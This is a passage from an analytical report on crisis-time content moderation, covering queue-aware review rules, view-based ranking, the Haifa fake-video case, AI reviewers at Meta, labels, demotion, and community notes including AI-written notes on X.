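A platform can limit the backlog by sending fewer posts for review when the queue is long. With fixed thresholds, it sends posts in the same range of scores however many are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule that takes the queue into account.

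In this model, software keeps or removes each new post according to its best guess about whether the post is harmful, then decides whether to send it to a reviewer as well. When a reviewer is free, the software chooses which waiting post they see next. The reviewer determines whether the post is harmful and reverses the software's decision if it was wrong.

The value of a human review depends on how likely the software's guess is to be wrong. Suppose that wrongly keeping a post and wrongly removing it do the same harm, one unit for each period the post would be in circulation. If a post has a 50% probability of being harmful, the expected loss is 0.5 units per period whether the software keeps or removes it. If the probability is 90%, the software removes the post and the expected loss is 0.1 units per period. Over 1,000 periods, a review could save 500 units for the first post and 100 for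 the second.

Under this rule, the software multiplies this saving by a fixed number and sends the post for review if the result is larger than the number of similar posts already waiting. If the fixed number is 0.1 (an invented value), the result is 50 for the uncertain post and 10 for the other. The software then sends only the uncertain post if 30 similar posts are waiting, but sends both if five are.

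This differs from the earlier ranking, where a 90% probability made a review more valuable, because the post is handled differently while it waits. If it stays up, a reviewer can prevent a very likely harm, but if the software has already removed it, the reviewer can only correct an unlikely mistake. A platform therefore has to decide what happens to posts in the queue before it chooses a ranking.

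Lykouris and Weng compared the rule with an idealised plan in which reviewers immediately check every post they accept for review. The rule's extra loss grows at most with the square root of the time that posts stay in circulation. If software or people make all the decisions, the extra loss can grow in direct proportion to that time. If posts circulated for 100 times as long, the upper limit on the rule's extra loss would be 10 times as high, while the extra loss from all-software or all-human moderation could be about 100 times as high.

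A simulation alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two reviewers for 1,000. The rule's extra loss stayed close to zero, while five methods that ignored the length of the queue did much worse. One of the five adjusted for arrivals and staffing, so good forecasts were not enough without knowing how many posts were waiting.

Software also learns from reviewers' decisions, but only about the posts it sends them. In a second simulation, Lykouris and Weng tested a problem this can cause, which is likely to arise in a crisis. A kind of post that was harmful 95% of the time arrived after another kind had already filled the queue. A simpler learning method never got any of the new posts reviewed in 100,000 periods, so it never learned that they were harmful. Lykouris and Weng solved this by adding a separate queue for kinds of post that the software did not yet know how to classify.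 This queue held only one post at a time, and reviewers always served it first.

A platform could do the same in the first hours of a war by having people check a few examples of each new kind of video, even if none ranks high enough for review by itself. The reviews would take little time, and the platform could apply what it learned to thousands of similar posts.

The model assumes that reviewers are always right and that the platform knows how long each post will keep attracting viewers. The rate of new posts and the level of staffing can change over time, but the share of each kind of post that is harmful stays fixed. All of these assumptions are doubtful in a crisis. The one about reviewers is the most serious, because often nobody can yet tell whether a video is real.

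### Posts whose future audience is uncertain

Platforms also cannot know in advance how many people will see a post. Gocmen and colleagues identify three ways of ranking posts that are used in practice. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability of a violation alone. Meta has multiplied that probability by the post's views in the latest period. The third, which Facebook's researchers considered, multiplies it by the views the post is expected to get.

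Even the methods that consider views can waste reviews on posts that are about to fade. Suppose one text post and one video arrive in each period and a reviewer can check only one post per period. The video is equally likely to fade or spread widely, and nobody can tell which until the next period. The table shows the harm each post does if nobody reviews it.

| | First period | Each of the next four periods | Total |
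|---|---|---|---|
| Text post | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Video that fades | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Video that takes off | 3 | 6 | 27 |

A new video does more harm than a text post, both in the first period (3 units against 2) and in total on average (15 against 10). Both methods therefore always choose the new video, and each text post does its full 10 units of harm. Waiting one period and reviewing the video only if it takes off reduces the average harm from 10 units per period to 8. Each video then does 3 units of harm during the wait, and half the text posts go unreviewed.

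Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a score for real queues. They add the post's views in the latest period to its predicted future views, up to a cap, and multiply the total by the probability of a violation. The cap matters most for posts with a small chance of a very large audience. Suppose one post has a 1% chance of 10 million further views and otherwise gets 1,000, while another is certain to get 20,000. Without a cap, the first post averages about 101,000 views and ranks far ahead. With a cap of 100,000, its average falls to about 2,000 and the second post is reviewed first. The platform can still review the first post later if it starts to spread widely.

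The researchers tested the method on the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos and assigned each video a random probability of breaking a rule. Reviewers could check between 1% and 20% of the queue. The method reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with existing practice. It could also match the better existing methods with 11–20% less reviewer time.

That is a useful gain for a large company, but the method assumes that flags arrive and reviewers work at steady rates. The right cap depends on how scarce reviewers are, so a cap chosen in a quiet month would be wrong during a surge. Waiting to see whether a post spreads widely also assumes that it does little harm in the first period. With daily data, that period is a whole day, and a false report of a burst dam can make a town evacuate within an hour.

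### How the Haifa video missed every reviewer

There were several chances in June 2025 to send the fake video of ruins in Haifa to a human reviewer. A user in the Philippines posted the 23-second video on a page with 161,000 followers. The caption mixed headlines about the war with unrelated subjects such as wildfires. Several people commented that AI had made the video.

Users reported the video nine times, but no human reviewed it, probably because a queue designed to reduce views of violating posts gives low priority to a post that breaks no rule. Even if the video had been getting 2,000 views a minute, its score would have been only 20 with a 1% probability of a violation, well below the text post's score of 90. Meta would have needed a separate score for posts that should stay up with a label.

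The nine reports may not have helped much, because reports can show that a post needs attention without showing why. The user who appealed to the Oversight Board complained that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" on its platform, and it is unclear whether the user knew the video was fake.

The video also remained unreviewed in the fact-checkers' queue, although AFP had rated a very similar clip as false. Meta applies such ratings only to identical and nearly identical copies, and the text added to this version may have prevented a match. If the rating had carried over, Meta would have demoted the video without another review.

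Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply its "High Risk AI" label, and nobody escalated the video to them before the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board did so on 18 November, five months after the video appeared, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). The Board found several other versions, all unlabelled, on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post.

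Meta's crisis protocol left the automated systems and thresholds unchanged, and it did not help the video reach a human reviewer. Meta had also declared the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral false claims. The fact-checkers published several fact-checks before the ceasefire but did not get to this post.

In its March 2026 ruling, the Oversight Board held that Meta should have escalated the video without waiting for anyone outside the company. The page had a large following, the video was viral, the classifier had flagged it and users had reported it. AFP's work on the similar clip should also have alerted Meta. Together, these signs were a good reason for a specialist to spend a few minutes on the video, even though none of them proved it was fake.

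The Board asked Meta to give automated systems and ordinary reviewers clearer ways to refer posts for high-risk labels, and to report how many such labels it applied in each quarter of 2026. It also argued that investigating the page earlier could have prevented the harm. The page was eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars programme until Meta removed it. Reviewing an account can take longer than reviewing a post, but it can be much more useful if the account keeps producing fakes.

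### Relying on outside partners

Meta's rule on dangerous misinformation depends on the judgment of expert partners. These include Trusted Partners, outside organisations that can alert the company to dangerous posts and trends. They may know things that a reviewer in another country could hardly work out from the post, such as which rumour has led to violence in a town before or what a phrase means in a local dialect.

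In the Haifa case, the Oversight Board said it was unacceptable for Meta to rely on these partners' silence instead of making its own assessment. The Board partly linked Meta's weaker response to partners' concerns with a large loss of capacity in the company's internal teams.

The more reliably partners report dangerous posts, the more strongly their silence about a post suggests that it is harmless. Suppose a post has a 10% probability of being dangerous, and partners report 1% of harmless posts by mistake. If they report 90% of dangerous posts, their silence lowers the probability to about 1%. If they report only 20%, because they are overworked or have stopped expecting a reply, the probability falls to about 8%.

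War makes the problem worse because partners may be without power or internet, or in danger themselves. The Board therefore recommended that Meta stop relying on outside signals to enforce this rule. The crisis protocol should provide staff to look for dangerous misinformation, and in-house experts who can judge it, label it and investigate the accounts behind it. Meta could still ask partners about local conditions, but it would have to initiate contact.

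In-house staff may misjudge a society they do not know and remove a rumour that residents have good reason to take seriously. This risk is a good reason to consult partners before removing a post, but a weaker reason to leave a viral post unexamined until a partner reports it, since a specialist can review the post and still decide to do nothing.

### What reviewers can add

Sending a post to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer can determine something the software could not. Reviewers are often good at judging meaning, such as recognising a joke, a threat in slang or a quotation that condemns what it quotes. But a reviewer who sees only a clip may be no better than the classifier at telling whether an explosion happened in Haifa that morning. Liang and colleagues found that people also mistake real footage for AI-generated video.

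The dam video from the previous section illustrates how to estimate the value of a review. It had a 30% probability of being false, and demoting it was the best choice for any probability between about 21% and 57%. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the clip calls 55% of false videos false, but also 45% of true ones. If the reviewer says "false", the probability rises to 34%, and if the reviewer says "true", it falls to 26%. The platform should demote the video either way, so the review doesn't change the decision.

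Suppose a reviewer speaks the local language, knows the valley and has time to call the dam's operator. This reviewer identifies 95% of false videos and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. A verdict of "false" raises the probability that the video is false to 89%, so the platform should remove it. A verdict of "true" lowers that probability to 2%, so the platform should leave the video alone. The expected harm falls from 27.9 units to about 3.8, not counting any harm done during the call.

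Reviewers must at least understand the language of a post, so posts in different languages wait in separate queues. In Facebook's simulator, reviewers could take only the jobs that matched their skills. A company may have enough reviewers overall but only enough Farsi speakers to review 50 of the 300 Farsi posts it flags each hour. Its English-speaking reviewers can't help, even if they are idle. The company would see the problem only if it measured waiting times separately for each language.

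Reviewers also need to know what is happening locally, as the misread images from the Southport riots showed. A short daily briefing on rumours, symbols and planned gatherings may be worth more than a second reviewer with no briefing. A second opinion helps when reviewers make different mistakes, but reviewers who lack the same fact are likely to make the same mistake.

In the Haifa case, an ordinary reviewer who recognised the video as fake had no authority to apply the high-risk label and could only have passed the case on. Reserving a measure for specialists makes sense when a mistake would do serious harm, but a limited label on one viral fake is easy to remove. During a crisis, a platform could let trained senior reviewers apply such labels and have specialists check a sample afterwards.

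Reviewers need time to find out the facts, but they also need to clear the queue. Makhijani and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between sending posts to the best-qualified reviewer and deciding quickly. They also describe a formula for ordering a queue in which some posts need urgent escalation and all have a deadline. The formula takes the probability that a post needs escalation and adds a bonus for the time it has already waited. With a larger bonus, fewer posts miss the deadline, but urgent ones wait longer.

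When software sends reviewers the posts it is least sure about, many will be posts that nobody can verify just by looking at them. Reviewers, like automated verifiers, therefore need to be able to answer "unknown". Platforms train their models on reviewers' decisions, so a forced guess can do lasting damage by entering the training data as fact. If a post marked "unknown" needs a location check, it can go to someone who can do one.

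### Meta's move from contractors to AI reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies and more on advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). These companies have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said it would deploy each system once that system consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta reserves some decisions for people, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

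By June, AI was already doing half of Meta's moderation work. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company planned to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this.

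AI reviewers could solve much of the overload problem. A company that needs to review another 1,000 posts an hour can run more copies of a model far more quickly than it can hire and train people. Meta says its systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that it can add capacity in any of them. If the systems review posts well in those languages, this would be a large improvement for speakers of languages with few reviewers.

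Meta's systems have produced strong early results, but on content unlike what people post in the first hours of a war. They found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Scams and solicitations usually contain much of the evidence needed to identify them, but a video of a missile strike may not contain the evidence needed to judge it. Meta's announcement gives no results for that kind of content.

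Some Meta employees think the company is rolling out AI moderation too fast. In June, one told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise online also reported internal complaints that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

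Employees made more specific complaints to the Guardian in November, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. They said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Users found it harder to get such mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and discovered that Meta had disbanded them.

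Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations, and that users can appeal. The company's figures and the employees' complaints could both be accurate, because an average can improve while a small category gets much worse. Suppose cases about a new war make up 2% of the total, and human reviewers are wrong in 10% of those cases and 10% of the rest. If AI is wrong in 30% of the war cases and about 8.3% of the rest, its average error rate is 8.7%. That is 13% lower than the human rate, even though AI makes three times as many mistakes about the war.

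AI reviewers also tend to repeat the same mistake, because copies of one model will mostly agree even when they are wrong. Human reviewers may interpret an ambiguous image in several ways, and their disagreement can alert a supervisor. Meta trains its models partly on earlier human decisions, which may be a poor guide to an event unlike any before it.

It would make sense to let AI handle routine posts and to move the reviewers this frees to new kinds of post, disputed facts and languages where the models perform poorly. Companies would then need to keep enough reviewers with the right skills between crises, when they may look like an unnecessary expense. A company can start more copies of a model within minutes, but may need months to rebuild a team that knows a region and the organisations working there.

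## Labels, slower distribution and corrections by users

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a video of a burning hospital is real has options between removing it and leaving it alone, such as labelling it or slowing its distribution. Staff can quickly withdraw these measures once they know the facts, but some of their effects last.

| Measure | What it does | How fast it can start | What lifting it cannot undo |
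|---|---|---|---|
| "Unverified" or AI label | Tells viewers about doubts or about the use of AI | At once if the file's metadata names an AI tool, otherwise usually after human review | Doubts that a wrong label planted |
| Warning screen | Hides the image until the viewer clicks | At once for copies of a known video | Views by people who scrolled past |
| Sharing prompt | Asks users to confirm before they share | At once after a label | Shares that users abandoned |
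| Temporary demotion | Shows the post to fewer people while it waits for review | Seconds after a classifier's flag | The audience lost during the wait |
| Automatic slowing | Limits how fast posts can spread, whatever they contain | As soon as a post reaches a set limit | The delay to true warnings |
| Loss of advertising income | Stops paying the account | After the platform finds a violation | Views the post already had |

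### Meta's three labels

Meta has three labels for manipulated media. According to the Oversight Board, the only detailed public description of them is in the Board's own decisions.

Meta's "AI Info" label indicates that AI was involved. Meta's software adds it automatically only to still images, using metadata that many image generators embed. Video and audio get it only if the user discloses the use of AI or Meta's policy specialists add it. The "High Risk" label is for digitally created or altered material that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter. The "High Risk AI" label is for material that meets the same test and shows reliable signs of AI. Only the specialists can apply the two high-risk labels.

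The label that matters most in a crisis is therefore the slowest to arrive. The faster label depends on honest disclosure and intact metadata, but a user who wants to deceive people will not disclose and can easily strip the metadata. Meta penalises users for failing to disclose only if they do so repeatedly and a case reaches its specialists.

All three labels require signs that someone created or altered the material digitally. The protest video from the Philippines qualified for a "High Risk" label because someone had added chants to it. Unedited footage of the Glasgow station fire with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv would not qualify for any of them. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) also considers Meta's threshold too high. It wants Meta to label material whenever there is a reasonable risk that it will mislead a significant part of the public.

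A label can protect a fake from the demotion that follows a fact-checker's "false" rating. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an advisory opinion from March 2026, says that Meta exempts some labelled AI media from fact-checks of their authenticity if the user has disclosed what is misleading. Viewers who overlook the label may still believe the fake.

### When a label or its absence misleads

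In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 war videos are fake, and a platform puts an AI label on 30 of the fakes and, by mistake, on 18 of the real videos. More than a third of the 48 labels are wrong. Of the 952 videos without a label, 70 are fake. An unlabeled video is therefore only slightly more likely to be real than any other video in the set, since about 7% of unlabeled videos are fake, compared with 10% of all the videos.

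Viewers may assume that the platform has checked an unlabelled video, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Meta's practice could encourage this assumption, because people who often see labels on AI-generated pictures may also expect them on AI-generated videos, which Meta cannot label automatically. The Oversight Board has also warned that unlabelled fakes can erode trust in everything else on a platform.

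Wrongly labelling authentic content as AI-generated does a different kind of harm. It adds to the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when real evidence can be dismissed as fake. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, notes that some open-source investigators used supposed AI detectors to dismiss authentic images during the 2026 Iran war. People would probably trust a platform's label more than an investigator's screenshot.

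An "unverified" label lets a platform warn users about a video without calling a real one fake. In 2021 TikTok began adding a banner to videos that its fact-checkers could not confirm, along with a prompt when someone tried to share one. The company reported that people shared such videos 24% less often in its test. This shows that the banner and prompt together change behaviour, but not that they reduce deception, since nobody knew how many of the videos were true.

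Labels may help more when their wording is specific. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people trusted explanations more than simple warnings that a post was misleading. "Nobody has confirmed where this was filmed" is more informative than "unverified". Another study in the review found that explanatory notes worked well against rumours people wanted to believe, while links to related news worked better against rumours that frightened them. For a rumour about a burst dam, a link to the latest flood bulletin may therefore be more useful than a label.

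### Warning screens, sharing prompts and automatic slowing

Warning screens cover distressing footage but do not tell viewers whether it is real. They are most useful once a platform has good reason to think a graphic video is authentic, because people can still watch it as evidence. A screen over a suspected fake protects viewers from the images but leaves the false claim in the caption uncorrected.

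Sharing prompts affect only people who are about to share a post. Meta shows a pop-up to users who try to reshare a post with one of its manipulated-media labels, and the pop-up's wording depends on whether AI was involved. The company told the Board that the pop-up may reduce the post's reach, but gave no figure. If the label is applied too late, the prompt also appears too late. In the Haifa case the post had no label, so nobody saw a prompt.

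Platforms can automatically slow the spread of posts without anyone judging them first. In April 2020 WhatsApp limited users to forwarding a message to one chat at a time if it had already passed through a chain of at least five people. The company said the number of such messages then fell by 70%. WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted messages, so the limit applied equally to rumours, jokes and accurate warnings.

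When a post spreads exponentially, slowing its distribution can give moderators much more time. If 1,000 people have seen a post and its audience doubles every ten minutes, 64,000 will have seen it after an hour. If slower distribution makes the audience double every 20 minutes, only 8,000 will have. A specialist could use that hour to check the post, for example by telephoning the operator of a dam it mentions.

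But if the dam really has burst, 56,000 people have missed an hour's warning. A platform could exempt emergency agencies, but the limit would still apply to the volunteers who post evacuation news during wildfires. Slowing distribution is better suited to posts about events far from their audience than to posts telling people nearby to leave their homes.

### Demotion while a post waits for review

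Some of Meta's systems only send suspected misinformation to fact-checkers, while others also demote it until someone reviews it. The approach depends partly on the country and language.

Meta demoted the video of the supposed pro-Duterte protest, showing it lower in the feeds of users outside the United States. The original post still received about 100,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, fact-checkers rated several similar videos false but never reviewed this one.

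A video demoted until review can stay demoted indefinitely if nobody reviews it. That did little harm here because the video was misleading, but a real video in the same queue would have stayed demoted too. One remedy is to end each demotion after a few hours unless a person renews it, but some fakes would then regain their reach because nobody had time to review them.

The Oversight Board's members disagree about whether posts with a high-risk label should also be demoted, as some of them wanted in the Haifa case. A fact-checker's "false" rating would already have demoted the post. Under Meta's current system, the reach of a fake therefore depends on whether a fact-checker or an in-house specialist reviews it first.

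In the Al-Shifa case, by contrast, the Board objected when Meta put genuine war footage behind a warning screen and also stopped recommending it. The two positions are consistent because this footage was a real record of possible abuses, not a deceptive fake. But they are hard to apply in the first hours, when a platform may not know whether footage is real.

Requiring platforms to demote every video they label could also reduce the number of labels. Suppose that a label alone prevents 4 units of harm if the video is fake and causes 1 if it is real, while a label with demotion prevents 9 and causes 6. A label alone is then worthwhile if the video is at least 20% likely to be fake, and adding demotion is worthwhile from 50%. A platform that must apply both or neither should act from 40%. Videos between 20% and 40% would then go without a useful label, and those between 40% and 50% would be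 demoted when a label alone would be better.

If Meta applies high-risk labels only when it is almost certain, this problem disappears and the case for automatic demotion is strong. But the whole Board asked Meta to apply these labels much more often, with help from automated systems. That would probably mean acting on weaker evidence, so it makes sense to decide on the label and the demotion separately.

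### X's rule on undisclosed AI war videos

X pays some users according to how many people see their posts, which rewards sensational fakes. On 3 March 2026, three days after the war with Iran began, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that users who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their share of revenue for 90 days, and that repeat offenders would lose it permanently.

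Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) calls the policy notably narrow because it covers only people in the revenue-sharing programme. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) points out that these users can still share unlabelled AI war footage. The policy also leaves out old footage with a false caption and AI-generated videos of earthquakes or riots.

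X relies on AI metadata and community notes to find violations, according to Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage* (2026). Brookings considers both weak, because users can remove metadata and few posts get a published note. Using notes this way also lets volunteers' ratings affect someone's income, so a war photographer could lose 90 days of payments if X acted on a mistaken note.

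The penalty may deter people who post fakes for money, but not governments and their supporters. Brookings cites a report that traced a campaign of identical deepfake videos, posted at coordinated times, to the Iranian regime. It also says that AI-generated videos of invented attacks received millions of views in the first two weeks of the war. The rule was in force for most of that time, so it did not stop these videos at once, though there might have been more without it.

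### How community notes work

X's Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta has built its own version from X's open-source algorithm. On X, contributors need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. They start by rating other people's notes, which earns them the right to write their own.

A contributor writes a short correction, usually with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. To find out who usually disagrees with whom, the algorithm uses only past ratings and knows nothing about anyone's politics. In simplified form, it tries to explain each rating as a sum:

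rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of −1 and +1, and ignore the first two terms. The first camp gives note A an average rating of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The algorithm attributes the difference to slant and gives the note a helpfulness of 0.5. Both camps give note B 0.7, so its helpfulness is 0.7. If nine-tenths of the raters came from the first camp, note A would have the higher simple average, at 0.82, but the algorithm would still rank note B higher. It publishes a note when its helpfulness passes a set threshold.

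The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, and only more ratings can overcome this, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). This keeps a few enthusiastic raters from getting a note published, but it also delays publication. In practice a note on X needs about ten ratings.

Until a published note's status locks after two weeks, more ratings can also remove it. The Oversight Board cites research suggesting that if 5–20% of raters act in bad faith, they can suppress helpful notes. On Meta's platforms, a note does not reduce a post's reach or income, and users cannot appeal a note they think is wrong.

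The score measures agreement among raters, which is a useful guide to accuracy when they can check the facts. One study of notes on X about COVID-19 and vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate. When nobody can yet check a claim, raters can rely on little except their existing views, and cautious raters may not rate the note at all.

### Delay and the share of notes that appear

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.8 million notes on X. Only 11.5% reached the agreement needed for publication, and those appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Other researchers have found average delays of 15 to 26 hours. The studies cover different periods, and a few very late notes can raise an average considerably, but even 15 hours is a long time in a crisis.

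Many posts get several proposed notes, so the share of posts that end up with a published one is slightly higher. It was 13.55% over the first four years, according to *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025). Meta reported in September 2025 that it had published about 6% of the notes proposed on its platforms.

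Notes change behaviour once they appear. In X's own experiments, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post. Another study in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues found that reposts fell by nearly half, but that notes took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

If a note appears after 80% of a post's audience has seen it and halves the remaining views, it prevents 10% of the total. If it appeared after only 30% had seen the post, it would prevent 35%. If only 13.55% of misleading posts get a note, a 10% reduction for each of those posts lowers total views of misleading posts by about 1.4%, assuming equal audiences. Even accurate and persuasive notes can therefore do little to limit a rumour's spread on its first day.

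Notes can also make people angrier. One study found 13.2% more anger in the replies to a post after a note appeared, with a stronger effect for political posts. That could matter during a riot, although the study did not examine whether the anger had any effect offline.

### Community notes in the 2024 riots and the 2026 war

Demos, a British think tank, studied posts on X about the Southport attack and the riots that followed. All the posts had at least one proposed note, but fewer than 5% displayed one, according to The New World's *the Southport riots and Twitter's failure* (2025). On the first day of rioting, notes took an average of 19 hours to appear. Posts that contained misinformation and never displayed a note received 86 million views, counting only posts still online almost a year later.

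Contributors could cite the police denial, but getting raters to agree was harder because the claims concerned Muslims and migrants, on whom raters were likely to be divided. Some proposed notes may also have deserved to fail, and the 5% figure does not separate those from notes that deserved to be published.

Demos also counted 92.7 million views of posts that threatened minority groups. Malik, a researcher at Demos, describes these findings in *From Southport to Epping, social media's failure to act* and calls for faster notes and stronger systems to remove racial and religious hatred. Removal is the more relevant remedy for threatening posts, because informing readers that the attacker was not an asylum seeker does not protect people in a hotel that a post urges others to burn.

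In May 2025 a driver hit people at Liverpool FC's victory parade, and the police quickly released the suspect's ethnicity and nationality to prevent rumours. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, says in *Fuelling Hate* (2025) that X still left the vast majority of false claims about the crash without a note. Releasing facts early helps, but it evidently does not ensure that notes appear.

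Brookings found that more than 5,000 Community Notes on X mentioned AI-generated content during the 2026 Iran war, the highest level so far. These made up 7–8% of all notes, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. Meanwhile, the share of all notes that contributors rated helpful had fallen.

The count measures suspected rather than actual use of AI. Some of the notes may have wrongly described real footage as AI-generated, and the search terms included words such as "bot" and "palm", which can appear in unrelated notes. More generally, Brookings points out that a company can move its own reviewers to a war but cannot decide which volunteers turn up, or whether they have the tools to judge a video.

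Demos and Full Fact propose a faster way to publish notes in emergencies. Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* (2025) describes fast-tracked notes that draw on outside experts. This would shorten the wait for agreement, but people who distrust experts would have less reason to trust the notes. A platform could reduce this problem by marking the notes as provisional and letting contributors rate them afterwards.

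### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rate them. X opened its system to AI writers that September. Each AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, and its daily limit then depends on how people rate its notes. It may publish 50 a day if its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 10% of all its sufficiently rated notes, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%.

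Li and Bakker tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right rated the AI notes more favourably on average, but 13% of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18% of the human ones.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. The AI writer had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes were written first. The AI notes therefore collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

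The AI writer did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources already exist. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Fabricated war footage seems closer to AI-generated content in this respect, since there may be no reliable source to cite in the first hours.

X's own AI writer has since become far more productive. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes shown on X while using only 22% of the ratings. AI writers overall have helped raise the daily number of published notes by 86%. X's writer wrote the first note on 60% of the posts that both it and others covered, partly because a writer with a good record can see posts after a single user asks Grok whether they are true.

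The system takes the newest posts in a queue first, drafts several notes and rejects those that raters are unlikely to approve. If its note has not been published, it tries again after one hour and after three hours, and it deletes notes that are doing badly. Retrying suits a crisis because evidence may arrive an hour after the first attempt.

Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs X, and they measure success by raters' approval rather than by an independent check of the facts. Their note writer also uses versions of Grok, the chatbot that repeatedly misidentified footage from Minab. If raters ask Grok to check a note, it may repeat the writer's mistake. People still have to rate the notes, and more than half of those awaiting a decision had fewer than ten ratings.

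AI can also help people improve their own notes. In an experiment by Mohammadi and Yasseri, 893 people wrote notes, then revised them after feedback from GPT-4. Counterarguments improved the notes most among people who engaged with them, but participants were less inclined to engage with counterarguments than with other feedback. This method might make a note more persuasive to the other side, but it adds a step for the writer.

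Meta does not plan to allow AI writers, though people may use AI to help draft notes that they must submit themselves. The Oversight Board shares some of the concerns behind this policy. It warns that malicious groups could train models to subtly favour their side, and that similar models could crowd out minority views. Meta reduces these risks by excluding AI writers, but it also forgoes most of the gain in volume and speed that X has reported.

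### Whether to use notes in countries at war

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when extending community notes beyond the United States. In its opinion of March 2026, the Board advised against introducing them in countries experiencing a crisis or protracted conflict.

Delay was one reason. Another was the Board's fear that armed groups or governments could coordinate ratings to get propaganda published, while people without safety or internet access could not take part. The algorithm could also do harm because it checks for agreement across one main division, while a country may be divided by religion, language and ethnicity at once. If two large groups disagree about politics but share a hatred of a minority, a note attacking that minority could look like a successful compromise.

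Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026), updated on 5 June, says the company is implementing the recommendation in part. Meta will consider the Board's criteria and report on its progress, and it acknowledges the advice not to expand into a market until it has dealt with the risk of direct harm. But it does not explicitly commit to excluding countries at war.

The case for notes is strongest where there is no other fact-checking. Meta had no fact-checkers in Iran during the 2025 war, and some languages have hardly any anywhere. Notes leave the original post up and give readers a source they can check. In a country with a censored press, anonymous contributors might publish facts that newspapers could not print. The Board accepted that notes can support free expression and did not oppose expanding their use in general. Many of the people it consulted wanted notes and professional fact-checking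 to work together, for example by giving certified fact-checkers a faster route to publication.

The Board's advice is also easier to follow before a launch than afterwards, because a country can be at peace when Meta introduces notes and at war a year later. Meta told the Board that it had not developed a way to adapt or suspend notes in a crisis, so the same algorithm and threshold would presumably stay in use. Switching notes off would remove the corrections that do get published, including accurate ones about where to find shelter. A more limited response would be to keep notes running, watch for coordinated ratings and send the most viewed posts with unpublished notes to fact-checkers.

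## Removing more on weaker evidence: what happened

Labels and community notes leave posts in place, but after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta also let its software remove more posts on weaker evidence. YouTube had done something similar in 2020, when its reviewers went home because of the pandemic. Both companies later disclosed some of the results.

### Meta's emergency thresholds

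The attack killed an estimated 1,200 people, and the attackers took about 240 hostages. During the first week, Hamas and another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, broadcast videos of hostages, and many people feared livestreamed executions. Israel immediately began a military campaign in Gaza. Violent and graphic posts surged on Meta's platforms.

Meta lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed posts for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. It told the Oversight Board that the change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta did this to prioritize safety, at the risk of wrongly removing more posts.

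In January 2024 Meta told the US senator Elizabeth Warren that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack. In a follow-up letter in March, Warren complained that Meta had not separated the two languages (Office of Elizabeth Warren, 2024). The total also combines removals with warning screens, and it doesn't show how many items Meta would have acted on at its usual thresholds or how many decisions were wrong.

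### The Al-Shifa and hostage videos

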